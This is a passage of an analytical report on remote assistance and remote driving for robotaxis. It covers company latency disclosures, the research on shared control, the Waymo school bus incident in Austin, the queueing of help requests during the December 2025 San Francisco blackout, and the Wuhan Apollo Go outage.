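| Waymo | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms overseas | Not published |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not published |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 ms |
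| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | Not published |
| Aurora | Withheld | Withheld |
| Tesla | Withheld | Withheld |

The figures may not be directly comparable. In the question Interiano reproduces in Aurora's reply, Markey asked how long a human takes to begin responding to a car's request, and how long the car takes to act on the human's input. A one-way network delay is a much narrower measure. Markey's office does not explain whether each company included the time to compress and display the video.

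Doubling a one-way delay gives only a rough estimate of the round-trip delay, because the delay can differ in each direction. Motional's round-trip total is 380 milliseconds, and most of that is on the way from the car, probably because video contains far more data than a command.

Waymo argued that physical distance matters less than network infrastructure. Markey's office replied that Waymo's own overseas delay is two-thirds higher than its domestic delay. That is a fair point about the network, but the difference is a tenth of a second, and a Waymo assistant typically takes seconds to answer a prompt. The extra delay would matter more if the assistants were steering the cars.

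Interiano explained that Aurora left out its figures because its specialists only advise, and a truck that gets no answer would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Tesla cannot make this argument because its operators can drive its cars. Tesla's figure, which would be the most useful in the table, is also missing.

### Who drives remotely

In a letter to Markey dated March 26, 2026, Tesla wrote that operators may take direct control in rare cases, as "the final escalation maneuver" after everything else has failed, according to Engadget's *Tesla's robotaxis are reportedly remotely driven by humans, sometimes*. TechSpot adds that an operator can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less. If the ADS grants access, the operator can then drive at up to 10 mph.

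These limits remove much of the danger from delay. With a half-second round trip, a car at 10 mph would travel only about 2.2 metres before a command took effect, plus the distance it covered while the operator reacted. But Tesla has not disclosed how often its operators drive, so outsiders cannot tell whether remote driving is a last resort.

Chinese robotaxi companies may use remote driving more widely. Miller (2026), in *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, writes that Baidu's Apollo Go and WeRide have remote operators who can drive the cars. This claim is unconfirmed, since it comes from a newsletter and not from either company. The newsletter gives no speed limits, delays or numbers of interventions.

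Other businesses, such as the start-ups Fernride and Vay, offer remote driving as their main product (Wolf, Taupitz and Diermeyer, 2024, *Should Teleoperation Be like Driving in a Car?*). But Aurora and May Mobility told Markey that their remote staff have no way to drive a vehicle. Interiano also presents this as a security measure, arguing that if Aurora's own staff cannot steer a truck remotely, an intruder cannot either.

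### Ways to make delay less harmful

A predictive display draws the car's probable current position over the delayed video, so the operator can steer by it. The software calculates this position from the car's last known position and speed and the commands the operator has already sent. This works well for the car, whose movements follow from its commands, but the software cannot account for a pedestrian who has changed direction since the camera captured the image.

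Wolf and colleagues also mention the "free corridor", a display that marks the stretch of road the car would need for an emergency stop if the connection failed at that moment. The operator must keep that stretch clear at all times.

In shared control, the operator steers but the car can correct the steering to avoid a collision. The correction happens on board, so it does not have to wait for the network. Schimpe and Diermeyer (2020), in *Steer with Me*, designed a version that repeatedly chooses the steering with the lowest cost:

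cost = w₁ × (departure from the operator's steering)² + w₂ × closeness to obstacles + w₃ × (changes in steering)²

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each part matters. The first part keeps the car close to what the operator asked for, the second pushes it away from obstacles, and the third keeps the ride smooth. The front corners of the car may not cross a boundary around each obstacle, whatever the weights. The software looks 2.4 seconds ahead and repeats the calculation every 0.05 seconds.

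Schimpe and Diermeyer tested shared control in a simulation, with software standing in for the operator and the car moving at 3 metres per second (about 7 mph). In one test, the simulated operator misjudged the distance to a row of four parked vehicles. The car crossed the safety boundary around the third vehicle without shared control, but when shared control was on, it steered around the boundary and then straightened up. The obstacles were all stationary, so the test does not show how the system would respond to a firefighter walking in front of the car.

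A newer system, in *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026), was tried on a real vehicle.

The operator sets a heading and a speed, and the system plans a path that the vehicle can follow. With this help, the vehicle's inner wheel stayed at least 0.2 metres inside the lane in every condition tested. Without it, the vehicle left the lane as speed and delay rose. Each result is an average of only three trials, but the pattern matches what the simulations predicted.

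Both kinds of help depend on the car perceiving the street correctly. If the software has mistaken smoke for a wall, shared control will steer the car away from the smoke. Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues (2024) note in *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* that the operator also has to work out why the car is not doing what they asked, which adds to their workload.

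The car needs to stop by itself if the connection drops. If the ADS is still working, the car can easily pull over, as several companies told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey their cars often do. If an operator has been steering because the ADS could not, the car may have no better option than to brake where it is. Wolf and colleagues point out that a car that has been sent a path in advance can instead follow the rest of it to a standstill.

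### A steering wheel or a mouse?

Researchers have tested remote driving with a wheel far more than the alternatives. Brecht and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2024, and every earlier comparison they found included direct control by the operator. Some of those studies found fewer collisions with shared control. One simulation found that sending the car a trajectory worked better with delay and on slippery roads but took longer. Brecht and colleagues held an expert workshop to compare the methods in more situations, which is a reasonable way to fill the gaps but cannot replace driving tests.

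Wolf and colleagues ran one such test in the same year. Seven experts drove a 1:10 scale car around a track about 30 metres long, using three sets of controls. With the first, they steered with a wheel and set the speed with buttons on it. With the other two, they marked a path on a map with a mouse or a touchscreen, then controlled the speed as the car followed it. The top speed was 0.35 metres per second, equivalent to 12.6 km/h for a full-size car.

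| Controls | Median time for a lap | Median usability (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Steering wheel | 80 s | Just below 70 |
| Mouse and keyboard | 101 s | 77.5 |
| Touchscreen | 111 s | 65 |

The steering wheel was the fastest, but the experts liked it least. Its median workload score was 53, against 34 for the mouse and keyboard. Wolf and colleagues call this difference significant, but their reported p-value of 0.2033 does not support that, so either the p-value or the claim is wrong. The wheel's usability entry is an average. The usual threshold for an acceptable usability score is 70.

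The wheel was also handicapped by its speed buttons, which the experts complained were hard to reach in corners. A real workstation would have pedals. Nobody hit anything with any of the controls, but the route was wide and had no moving obstacles. Wolf and colleagues recommend marking a path when there is time and using a wheel when speed matters. An ambulance waiting behind the car would be a reason to use the wheel, although the study did not test anyone under that kind of pressure.

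### When remote driving is worth the risk

The main argument for remote driving is that it can move a car whose ADS cannot sense the street or plan a way through it. But remote driving still needs working cameras, a connection, and a car that responds to commands. Brecht and colleagues looked at 2,629 disengagements, cases in which an ADS stopped driving, from California reports for December 2020 to November 2021. They judged that a remote operator could in principle deal with failures in sensing, locating the car and planning, but not with the 137 actuator failures or the 135 failures of software components, which together make up about 10 percent of the total. The data are old, and today's cars may fail in different proportions, but a remote operator still cannot fix a broken steering motor.

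TechSpot reports that Tesla's ADS has to grant access before a remote operator can drive the car. If so, an ADS that has failed completely might be unable to grant it, and somebody would have to go to the car.

A drawback of remote driving is that the ADS can no longer reject a bad path. If the remote driver steers the wrong way, the car turns that way unless it has shared control. The driver also has a narrower view than someone in the car, cannot feel it move, and must give it their full attention until the car is clear. A link that can steer a car is also a more attractive target for attackers than one that only carries advice.

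These objections are strongest at normal traffic speeds and weakest for short, slow moves. In the burning street, the car has to reverse a few metres and turn into an alley. At 5 mph it would travel about 0.7 metres during a 0.3-second delay, which a trained operator could allow for. The greater danger is a firefighter stepping behind the car, outside the rear camera's view.

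## What happens when the remote assistant is wrong?

In the clearest public example of wrong remote advice, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped correctly for a school bus, then drove past it because a remote assistant gave the wrong answer. These details come from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account that investigators may still revise.

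At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, the bus stopped in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students. The street has two through lanes in each direction and no median. The bus was flashing its red lights and had both stop arms out. Stop arms are stop signs that swing out from the driver's side, and Texas law requires drivers to stop for them and stay stopped.

An empty Waymo car coming the other way, in the left eastbound lane, was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars drove past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car's ADS sent a prompt: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went past, this time in the right eastbound lane. Then an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car passed the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed in all, and there was no crash.

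Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, writes that the passing cars led the Waymo car to prompt the remote assistant. But the NTSB does not explain what triggered the prompt, why the assistant answered no, what was on the screen, or how long the answer took.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey suggested that the assistant may not have held a US driver's licence, or that a slow connection may have delivered an outdated picture. Neither explanation fits well. Waymo's assistants with foreign licences work abroad, and this one was in Michigan. A delay of a fraction of a second would not hide signals that stayed on while several cars went by, although a frozen picture might.

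### A recall for a different fault

Waymo's cars had been passing stopped school buses for months by then. On September 22, 2025, one in Atlanta stopped beside a bus, then steered around the front of it, close to students getting off, and drove away along the other side. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the manoeuvre and opened a federal investigation that October. The agency had only one media report to go on, but thought earlier incidents were likely because the cars were covering about two million miles a week.

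By late November, the Austin school district had documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The district asked Waymo to stop operating at pick-up and drop-off times. In Topka's email *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it would do so, and Waymo refused.

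On December 10, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. It had already finished installing the update on November 17, so nobody had to bring a car in. Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The ADS has a feature that stops it from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. In August, Waymo changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the road. Waymo linked 12 citations and no collisions to this fault.

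The recall therefore fixed an error that the software made on its own. But in January the car stopped, sent a question to a remote assistant and moved after the assistant answered. The update may have worked as intended that morning until the assistant's answer undid its effect, but the NTSB has not concluded this.

The faulty software behind the recall may also explain only some of the earlier violations. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports nine violations in Atlanta since May 2025. That software did not reach most of the fleet until mid-September, so any violation before then must have had another cause.

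### Violations after the fix

By late January, Austin's count of violations had risen to 23. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that at least four of the city's violations happened after the November update. On January 14, two days after the wrong answer from Novi, a Waymo car passed a bus on a special-needs route. The NTSB later added a March 25 case to its investigation, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* (2026).

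In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a recall had fixed the problem. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. Both statements can be true, but the absence of citations is weaker evidence than it sounds, because schools close for the summer and police can issue a citation only if somebody records the violation. Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, argues that many more cases probably go unrecorded where buses have no cameras. Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that the total is hidden, so outsiders cannot work out how many incidents "most" refers to.

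The NTSB opened its own investigation on January 23, 2026, and expected it to take 12 to 14 months, so the final report should come in early 2027. The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order them. Lung and Carlson (2026) write in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that transportation companies typically adopt its recommendations. Koopman is less optimistic about regulators, and *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* lists six recommendations for which the NTSB rated the response of NHTSA or its parent department unacceptable.

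### What the ADS can and cannot reject

Zoox wrote in its letter that its robotaxi "would not act upon any resulting guidance that conflicts with reality", one of the broadest assurances from the companies that the ADS would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on such assurances. I agree, but it casts much more doubt on them for some kinds of advice than for others.

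Sensors can catch a path that runs into something, which is the example in Motional's letter. Nothing in the Austin case contradicts that.

A wrong answer about meaning, such as "the signals are off", is different because it does not put any object in the car's way. The lane ahead was probably clear, and other drivers were using the road as if the bus were parked. Waymo noted in its recall report that a car's sensors still detect people while it drives past a bus. That lowers the risk, but drivers have to stop because a child may step out from where nobody can see them. Waymo says its car had braked to under 6 mph when it hit the child in the Santa Monica crash eleven days later.

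If the ADS could always tell whether a bus's signals were on, it would have no need to ask. However, McNamara wrote that Waymo's cars send prompts even when they could confidently continue, so the ADS may already have an estimate of its own to compare with the answer. Suppose it puts the chance that the signals are on at p, and an assistant gives the wrong answer with probability e. After a "No", the chance that the signals are on is:

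p × e ÷ [p × e + (1 − p) × (1 − e)]

The table assumes that assistants are wrong one time in 50. The last column assumes that two assistants answer separately and that their mistakes are unrelated. These numbers are illustrative, and Waymo has not published its own.

| The car's estimate that the signals are on | After one "No" | After two "No"s |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 0.04% |
| 70% | 4.5% | 0.1% |
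| 95% | 28% | 0.8% |

Whether the car should go depends on how bad each mistake would be. If passing a loading bus is 100 times as bad as waiting for no reason, the car should go only when the chance that the signals are on is below about 1 percent. One "No" does not bring the chance that low in any row of the table, even when it comes from a person who is right 98 percent of the time. An ADS that treats the answer as final ignores its own evidence when that evidence is most useful.

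### Why an assistant might miss a stop sign

A remote assistant can miss even flashing lights and two stop signs, because the assistant sees them under worse conditions than a driver on the street. The driver watches the bus slow down and the stop arms swing out. The assistant joins afterward and has to build what researchers call situation awareness, an understanding of what is nearby, what it means and what is likely to happen next.

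Understanding the traffic around a car takes time. In *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?* (2017), Lu, Coster and de Winter showed 34 people animated clips, 1 to 20 seconds long, of traffic on a three-lane road. After each clip, the participants placed the cars on a plan of the road and judged how fast each was moving relative to their own. They placed the cars more accurately after longer clips, up to about 7 to 12 seconds, and their judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds.

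The experiment was about drivers taking back control of an automated car, but the participants were looking at a screen, as remote assistants do. Spotting a stop arm is easier than remembering the positions of several cars, so the few seconds a Waymo assistant typically takes may be plenty when the view is good, but they leave little time to correct a mistaken first impression.

The assistant in Austin may not have had a good view. Three cars passed the bus in the lane between it and the Waymo car, and each could have briefly hidden the stop arms. The traffic could also have been misleading, because someone who opens a video and sees cars flowing past a bus could reasonably assume that the bus isn't loading. The drivers who broke the law may have made the assistant's mistake more likely, though only the full investigation can show whether they did.

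Pressure to answer quickly could make this worse. Waymo measures its assistants on correctness and handling time, and Motional also tracks how long its agents take to resolve a request. When an assistant makes a mistake, Waymo immediately decertifies them until they complete remedial training. This gives assistants a strong reason to be careful, but it could also discourage them from reporting errors nobody else has noticed. May Mobility turns poorly handled sessions into training simulations and counsels the agent individually, which seems more likely to reveal errors.

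Fatigue is another possible cause of mistakes, and the companies manage it differently. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's agents work under eight hours and take a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. None of the companies has published error rates by hour of shift. Most experiments on remote operators' workload, including Neumeier's, concern steering. An assistant who answers yes-or-no questions all day has a different problem, because a dangerous question may look much like the routine ones before it.

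The wording of the question could also have contributed. "Is this a school bus with active signals?" combines two questions, so "No" could mean that the vehicle isn't a school bus or that its signals are off. A hurried reader might also take "active signals" to mean turn indicators. The question leaves out the fact that the car will drive past the bus if the answer is "No". "Is a stop arm out or a red light flashing?" would be clearer, especially with "I can't tell" as a third choice.

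### Ways to catch a wrong answer

A second assistant could check the answer before the car moves. In the table, this brings the risk below 1 percent in every row, but only because the calculation assumes the two people's mistakes are unrelated. If a passing car hides the stop arm in a clip they both watch, they will probably make the same mistake. The second person should get a different camera angle or a later clip, and should not see the first answer. Only a "No" needs this check, since a "Yes" keeps the car where it is, so the extra work would be limited.

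The car could also stay stopped by default while its own software detected a stop arm or flashing red lights, whatever the assistant said, and send another prompt if nothing changed. This default suits a school bus well, because everyone else is supposed to be waiting too and the stop usually ends by itself. It would be a bad rule at a fire, where the stopped car may be blocking an ambulance. So the ADS would need different defaults for different scenes, and it would have to recognise which scene it was in.

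Another option is to require assistants to mark what they have seen on the video. To answer "No", an assistant would have to mark the folded stop arm and the dark lights. The ADS could then check that part of the image again and keep the car stopped if it detected an extended sign. This would help because sensors are better at checking whether an object is there than at judging what a scene means. Marking the video would also slow the assistant down, and an assistant who couldn't find the stop arm would have to say so.

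Flashing lights are easy to miss in a short look at a video because they are dark for part of each cycle. A replay of the ten seconds before the prompt would show the lights flashing and perhaps the arms swinging out. Waymo's assistants can already rewind the video, so the simplest change would be to play those seconds automatically before the answer buttons appear. The NTSB does not say whether the assistant in Novi rewound the video. Waymo and the Austin district discussed collecting data on different light patterns in December, which suggests that the software also had trouble with them.

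Koopman suggests two precautions that do not depend on the remote assistant's answer. Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars, or used the software that tracks school buses to keep the cars away from them. Either would have been somewhat inconvenient for the company while it worked on a lasting fix.

### The right answers nobody hears about

Waymo's defenders can fairly reply that wrong answers make the news, while correctly telling a car that a lane is closed produces no headline or police report. An assistant's help after the Santa Monica crash is a rare public example of remote staff doing their job. Motional told Markey that its remote agents had never caused or contributed to a crash or near miss. Waymo withheld its answer to the same question, calling it confidential.

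Waymo and Koopman disagree about whether the cars do better than human drivers. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told CBS News that the cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week and perform better than human drivers, who he said had committed more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo does perhaps ten times worse. Total violations can't settle the question, because there are far more human drivers than Waymo cars. A fair comparison would use violations per encounter with a loading bus, on the same streets and at the same hours.

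One reader of Koopman's post asked whether rare failures are acceptable if driverless cars save lives overall. They might be if the only alternative were to take the cars off the road, but a company can also keep them running and change how they handle a doubtful "No".

Testing the quality of remote advice would require a random sample of prompts. Reviewers would judge each scene without seeing the assistant's answer, then compare the two. They would also need to know what the ADS would have done without help, since a correct answer adds nothing if the car was already going to do the right thing. Waymo says it logs all interactions and audits them regularly, so much of the necessary data should already exist.

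The sample would have to be large. If reviewers find no errors in n answers, they can be about 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below 3 ÷ n. Showing that assistants are wrong less than once in 1,000 times would therefore take about 3,000 answers without an error. Those answers should all concern prompts where an error could hurt somebody, because thousands of correct answers about clean seats could otherwise hide a poor record on school buses.

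## What happens when many cars ask for help at once?

Even a remote assistant who makes no mistakes can be too busy to answer. On February 17, 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide, including the Event Response Team, for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per assistant. The cars were driving more than four million miles a week. With 70 people on duty around the clock, assistants work a total of 11,760 hours a week, or one hour for about every 340 miles driven.

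These ratios don't show how busy the assistants were. The published figures are consistent with each assistant getting about one prompt every three hours, if a car sends one every 1,000 miles, or 68 an hour, if it sends one every five miles. The 43 cars also include some that are parked or charging, and not every assistant is certified for every type of request.

All seven companies withheld from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey the rate at which their cars request help. Waymo argued that the rate is a poor measure of how well the ADS drives. Even if that is true, a city needs both the rate and the time each answer takes to work out whether anyone will be free to respond.

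### How a line forms

The strain on a team of assistants depends on three numbers:

load = requests per minute × minutes per request ÷ assistants on duty

At a load of 90 percent, the assistants are busy nine-tenths of the time. That sounds safe, but requests arrive unevenly. When several come together some have to wait, and a team with little spare time is slow to catch up. For a single assistant, if requests arrive at random and take varying times to answer, the standard result is:

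average wait = time per request × load ÷ (1 − load)

The wait grows sharply near full load because the last term shrinks towards zero. The table assumes 30 seconds per request, an illustrative figure. The last column uses the Erlang C formula, which call centres use to plan staffing.

| Load | Average wait with one assistant | Average wait with 70 sharing one line |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 minutes | Under 1 second |
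| 90% | 4.5 minutes | 1 second |
| 95% | 9.5 minutes | 5 seconds |
| 99% | 50 minutes | 39 seconds |

A large team handles simultaneous requests far better than a small one because someone is nearly always about to finish. But its short waits give little warning of trouble, so a manager who sees an average wait of five seconds may not realise that the team is 95 percent busy. Once the load passes 100 percent, the line grows for as long as the overload lasts. A smaller group, such as the assistants certified for the hardest requests, would reach long waits sooner.

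Both columns assume that cars run into trouble independently of each other, which isn't true when something confuses a whole city's cars at once. Suppose, again for illustration, that 70 assistants take 30 seconds over each request, so together they clear 140 requests a minute. If 1,000 cars each ask for help after every two minutes of driving, they send 500 requests a minute, and the backlog grows by 360 a minute.

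The line can't keep growing at that rate if each car stands still until it gets an answer, because a waiting car doesn't reach the next junction and ask again. It settles at about 650 cars, each waiting more than four and a half minutes, so most of the fleet is standing in the road. The 280 cars still driving send 140 requests a minute, which is as many as the assistants can answer. Keeping up with the original 500 requests a minute would take 250 assistants.

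### San Francisco, December 20, 2025

On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation of the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) gave its fullest account of what followed in a January 30 filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the two state agencies that regulate robotaxis. Waymo had 829 cars drive in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

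Waymo's ADS treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sends an assistant a request to confirm that the car can go. The car waits for the answer, which it doesn't do with many other requests. The company adopted these checks out of caution during early deployment, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), and they had worked in smaller outages. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday.

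By Waymo's account, the first few hours went without notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. the number of confirmation requests rose well above normal, answers slowed down, and some cars waited at dark junctions for a reply. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

City records in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) show problems much earlier. The agency filed the comments with the same commission on behalf of the police, fire and emergency departments. At 2:20 p.m. the first fire crew to reach the burning substation found a Waymo car in the way, and firefighters had to move it so that other units could get in. The city's 911 dispatchers began calling Waymo's hotline for first responders at around 3 p.m., about two hours before the surge that Waymo describes.

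During the power cut, dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline by about 8 p.m. and spent two hours and 36 minutes on them, most of it on hold. One person was on the line for 53 minutes. The hotline had also had trouble before the power cut. During an emergency on June 8, 2025, dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without getting an effective response, and Waymo addressed the problem only after the mayor texted. In December the mayor had to contact the company again.

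Two of the calls show what the waiting cost:

- An ambulance set out at 5:14 p.m. for an address near Natoma and 7th Streets and met a disabled Waymo car on the way. Staff called the hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55 to ask when Waymo's field team would arrive. The ambulance was 40 minutes late.
- Firefighters set out for a burning building off Grant Avenue at 5:32 p.m. The first unit got there in four minutes, but a Waymo car was fully blocking the street when another unit followed. A dispatcher called at 5:43 and was still on hold ten minutes later.

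Waymo later told city officials that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on the hotline, according to the county transportation authority (SFCTA). While cars sat in the street, callers who could have told Waymo which ones to move first had to wait longer to get through.

### How many cars got stuck

Press figures for the power cut vary, mostly because reporters confused stops with cars. Waymo logged 1,593 stops in the affected area that lasted at least two minutes and met the commission's definition of a car that cannot proceed without outside help. It had 829 cars in the area, so each car stopped nearly twice on average. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA both describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. A Waymo spokesperson gave The Voice of San Francisco the lower figure, which counts cars.

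Waymo argues that even 1,593 overstates the effect of the dark signals, since it includes stops for ordinary congestion and other drivers' mistakes. That is reasonable, but the filing doesn't break down the total. It also doesn't give the length of the stops, so a two-minute wait counts the same as blocking a junction for an hour.

More than 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo told KQED that its own roadside staff or tow trucks made 62 retrievals and that responders moved a car twice, while SFCTA puts the total at 63 or more. SFMTA found at least four cases of responders moving cars, and thinks the real number is higher because crews don't stop to record this during an emergency.

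The agency also counted 42 separate reports of trouble with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven involved stalled Waymo cars blocking public transit vehicles, one of which was 41 minutes late. Most of the 42 came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, a step that stops new bookings but does not move cars already stuck in traffic.

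At a January conference, Waymo's lawyer told the commission that the number of stalled cars was confidential, citing trade secrets (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). Three weeks later, Waymo voluntarily disclosed the number but reserved the right to withhold such data in future.

### One cause, several shortages

Soon after the event, the legal scholar Smith offered three possible explanations in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The cars might have lost their wireless connection, or they might have rejected everything the assistants suggested. Or Waymo might have received more requests than its staff could handle and sorted and assigned them poorly, which can cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone. Waymo's account supports the idea that there were too many requests, but it doesn't include how well the company sorted them.

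The order of answers matters because robotaxis can block each other, as Smith noticed in pictures of the jams. If five Waymo cars are stopped in one lane and the last in line gets its answer first, the four ahead still block it. A system that handles each car's request separately would still count that request as resolved.

Koopman, quoted in Fortune (2025), called the event an "operational management failure" and did not think the software in the cars had failed. This separates management from software a little too sharply, because the software's cautious rule about dark traffic signals created the requests. The rule was sensible for a small fleet in a small outage, but Waymo's managers had let the fleet grow too large for it.

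A power cut also weakens what a company needs to recover from it. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that this one knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic signals. Waymo doesn't mention lost connections in its filing, so they may have played no part, but a slow network would delay every answer just as requests pile up. Some of Waymo's facilities lost power, which is why it had begun calling cars back at around 3 p.m., and its roadside crews had to get through jammed streets. The city's 911 operators took 3,978 calls, about 40 percent more than on an average day, and had less time to spend on hold.

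Human drivers would also have had trouble at the dark junctions, and some surely blocked the road, but each would have decided alone when to go. The Next Web (2026) notes that a driver who falls ill at the wheel creates one hazard, while a failure across a fleet can create hundreds at once.

### The city's hearing in March

On March 2, 2026, a committee of San Francisco's elected Board of Supervisors questioned three Waymo managers and heard from the city's emergency, fire and transport departments. Chinmay Jain, who is responsible for how the cars drive, gave much the same explanation as the filing and added that PG&E's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic. Sam Cooper, who runs incident response, apologised. He said Waymo had not immediately stopped trips in progress because it wanted riders to reach their destinations.

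Supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked how Waymo could rely on assistants in the Philippines to judge conditions in San Francisco. Jain replied that their location "had no implications" for the outage. He is probably right about the delays, since the slower overseas connection adds very little to a wait of most of an hour. The number of people on duty deserves more scrutiny. Waymo would not tell the supervisors the ratio of remote staff to cars, even though it had published both figures two weeks earlier. It has never published how many assistants were working on the evening of December 20, or how many more it could have called in.

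The emergency department's director, Mary Ellen Carroll, objected to responders becoming "a default roadside assistance" for the cars. Mahmood compared the 53-minute call with the 30-second answer time required by a state law due to take effect that July. But the city can't regulate robotaxis. According to the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Land Use and Transportation Committee Meeting Minutes* (2026), the committee voted to file the hearing, a step that imposed nothing on Waymo.

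### Which remedies shorten the line?

The 1,000-car example gives a rough way to compare remedies. Each row changes one thing and leaves the rest alone.

| Change | Cars waiting in line |
|---|---|
| None | About 650 |
| Each car asks half as often | About 370 |
| Twice as many assistants | About 300 |
| Half the cars leave the road | About 150 |
| Each car asks a quarter as often | Almost none |

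The cheapest remedy is to cut needless requests, and Waymo has put much of its effort into this. It can now mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there treat dark signals as part of a power cut and request fewer confirmations. The drawback is that each car then makes more decisions without human help at junctions where other drivers are behaving unpredictably. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that the cars can manage this, though Waymo hasn't said how many involved an assistant or a near miss.

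Reserve staff would help with any kind of surge. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, argues in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that the federal government should require companies to have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Jain told the supervisors that Waymo can already add assistants to match demand. Cooper said the company had improved its staffing for major incidents but could not give a number. In the example, even doubling the staff leaves 300 cars in line, and new assistants need training and certification before they can help. A company would also have to pay for a large reserve that has little to do on an ordinary day.

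Giving priority to cars that block something important gets them help sooner but makes other cars wait longer. If one request in 20 came from a car in an ambulance's path, the assistants in the example would get at most 25 of those a minute and could answer nearly all of them immediately. These cars are hard to identify, though. A car stopped at a dark signal may not detect that an ambulance is stuck three vehicles behind it, but the dispatcher on the hotline knows exactly where the ambulance is. Waymo told the hearing that it had created a kind of triage system and given its hotline staff more training. The hotline also needs staff who stay on it during a surge of requests from cars, or dispatchers with the most useful information will again wait on hold.

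Pulling cars over early helps most when the cause is likely to last. Waymo now has an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests for help at dark traffic signals. On December 20, nearly an hour passed between the surge and the suspension of service, so an alert at 5 p.m. could have helped a lot if managers had acted on it. Acting only after a surge may still be too late, because a car needs a clear road to reach a parking space. City dispatchers were reporting trouble two hours earlier, and a rule for pulling cars over based on their calls might have worked better.

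Smith has also been pressing SAE to set a minimum standard for the minimal risk condition, or safe stop, so that halting in a live traffic lane would not qualify. If a car waits there for help in a way a human driver would not, he says, it arguably belongs at Level 3 rather than Level 4, because it depends on a person to get it out of the way.

Waymo told the state commission that the outage raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's current rulemaking, because Waymo had already identified the necessary improvements. SFMTA wants the commission to require companies to expand their emergency plans as their fleets grow, and to test those plans in exercises with city agencies. The city has the better argument, because outsiders can't check an improvement to staffing when they don't know the staffing, and the next emergency may not involve traffic signals that have lost power.

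On July 4, 2026, crowds and heavy traffic gathered for fireworks over the Golden Gate Bridge, and more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for the show, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). Others stopped in traffic lanes and trapped the city's shuttle buses. The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) reports that several ran out of battery. Neither account establishes whether the cars were waiting for assistants. Either way, keeping most of the cars away from the crowd probably would have helped, but marking a blackout area would not have.

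### When the link itself fails in Wuhan

Adding remote assistants doesn't help if the cars can't reach them. Cars may have been unable to reach their assistants in Wuhan, China, on March 31, 2026, when at least 100 robotaxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped. Police began receiving reports of blocked roads at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global (2026), and sent officers to respond with Apollo Go staff. Police reported no injuries and said they suspected a system failure.

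Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, describes a passenger whose car stopped abruptly one evening on an elevated section of a ring road. The app still showed the trip as active. He called customer service repeatedly and got no answer. About half an hour later, a recorded voice in the car mentioned a "network issue". The car left the main carriageway only after its SOS system responded. He could have opened the doors, but he stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. The 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. Online videos showed that other drivers had hit some of the stopped cars from behind.

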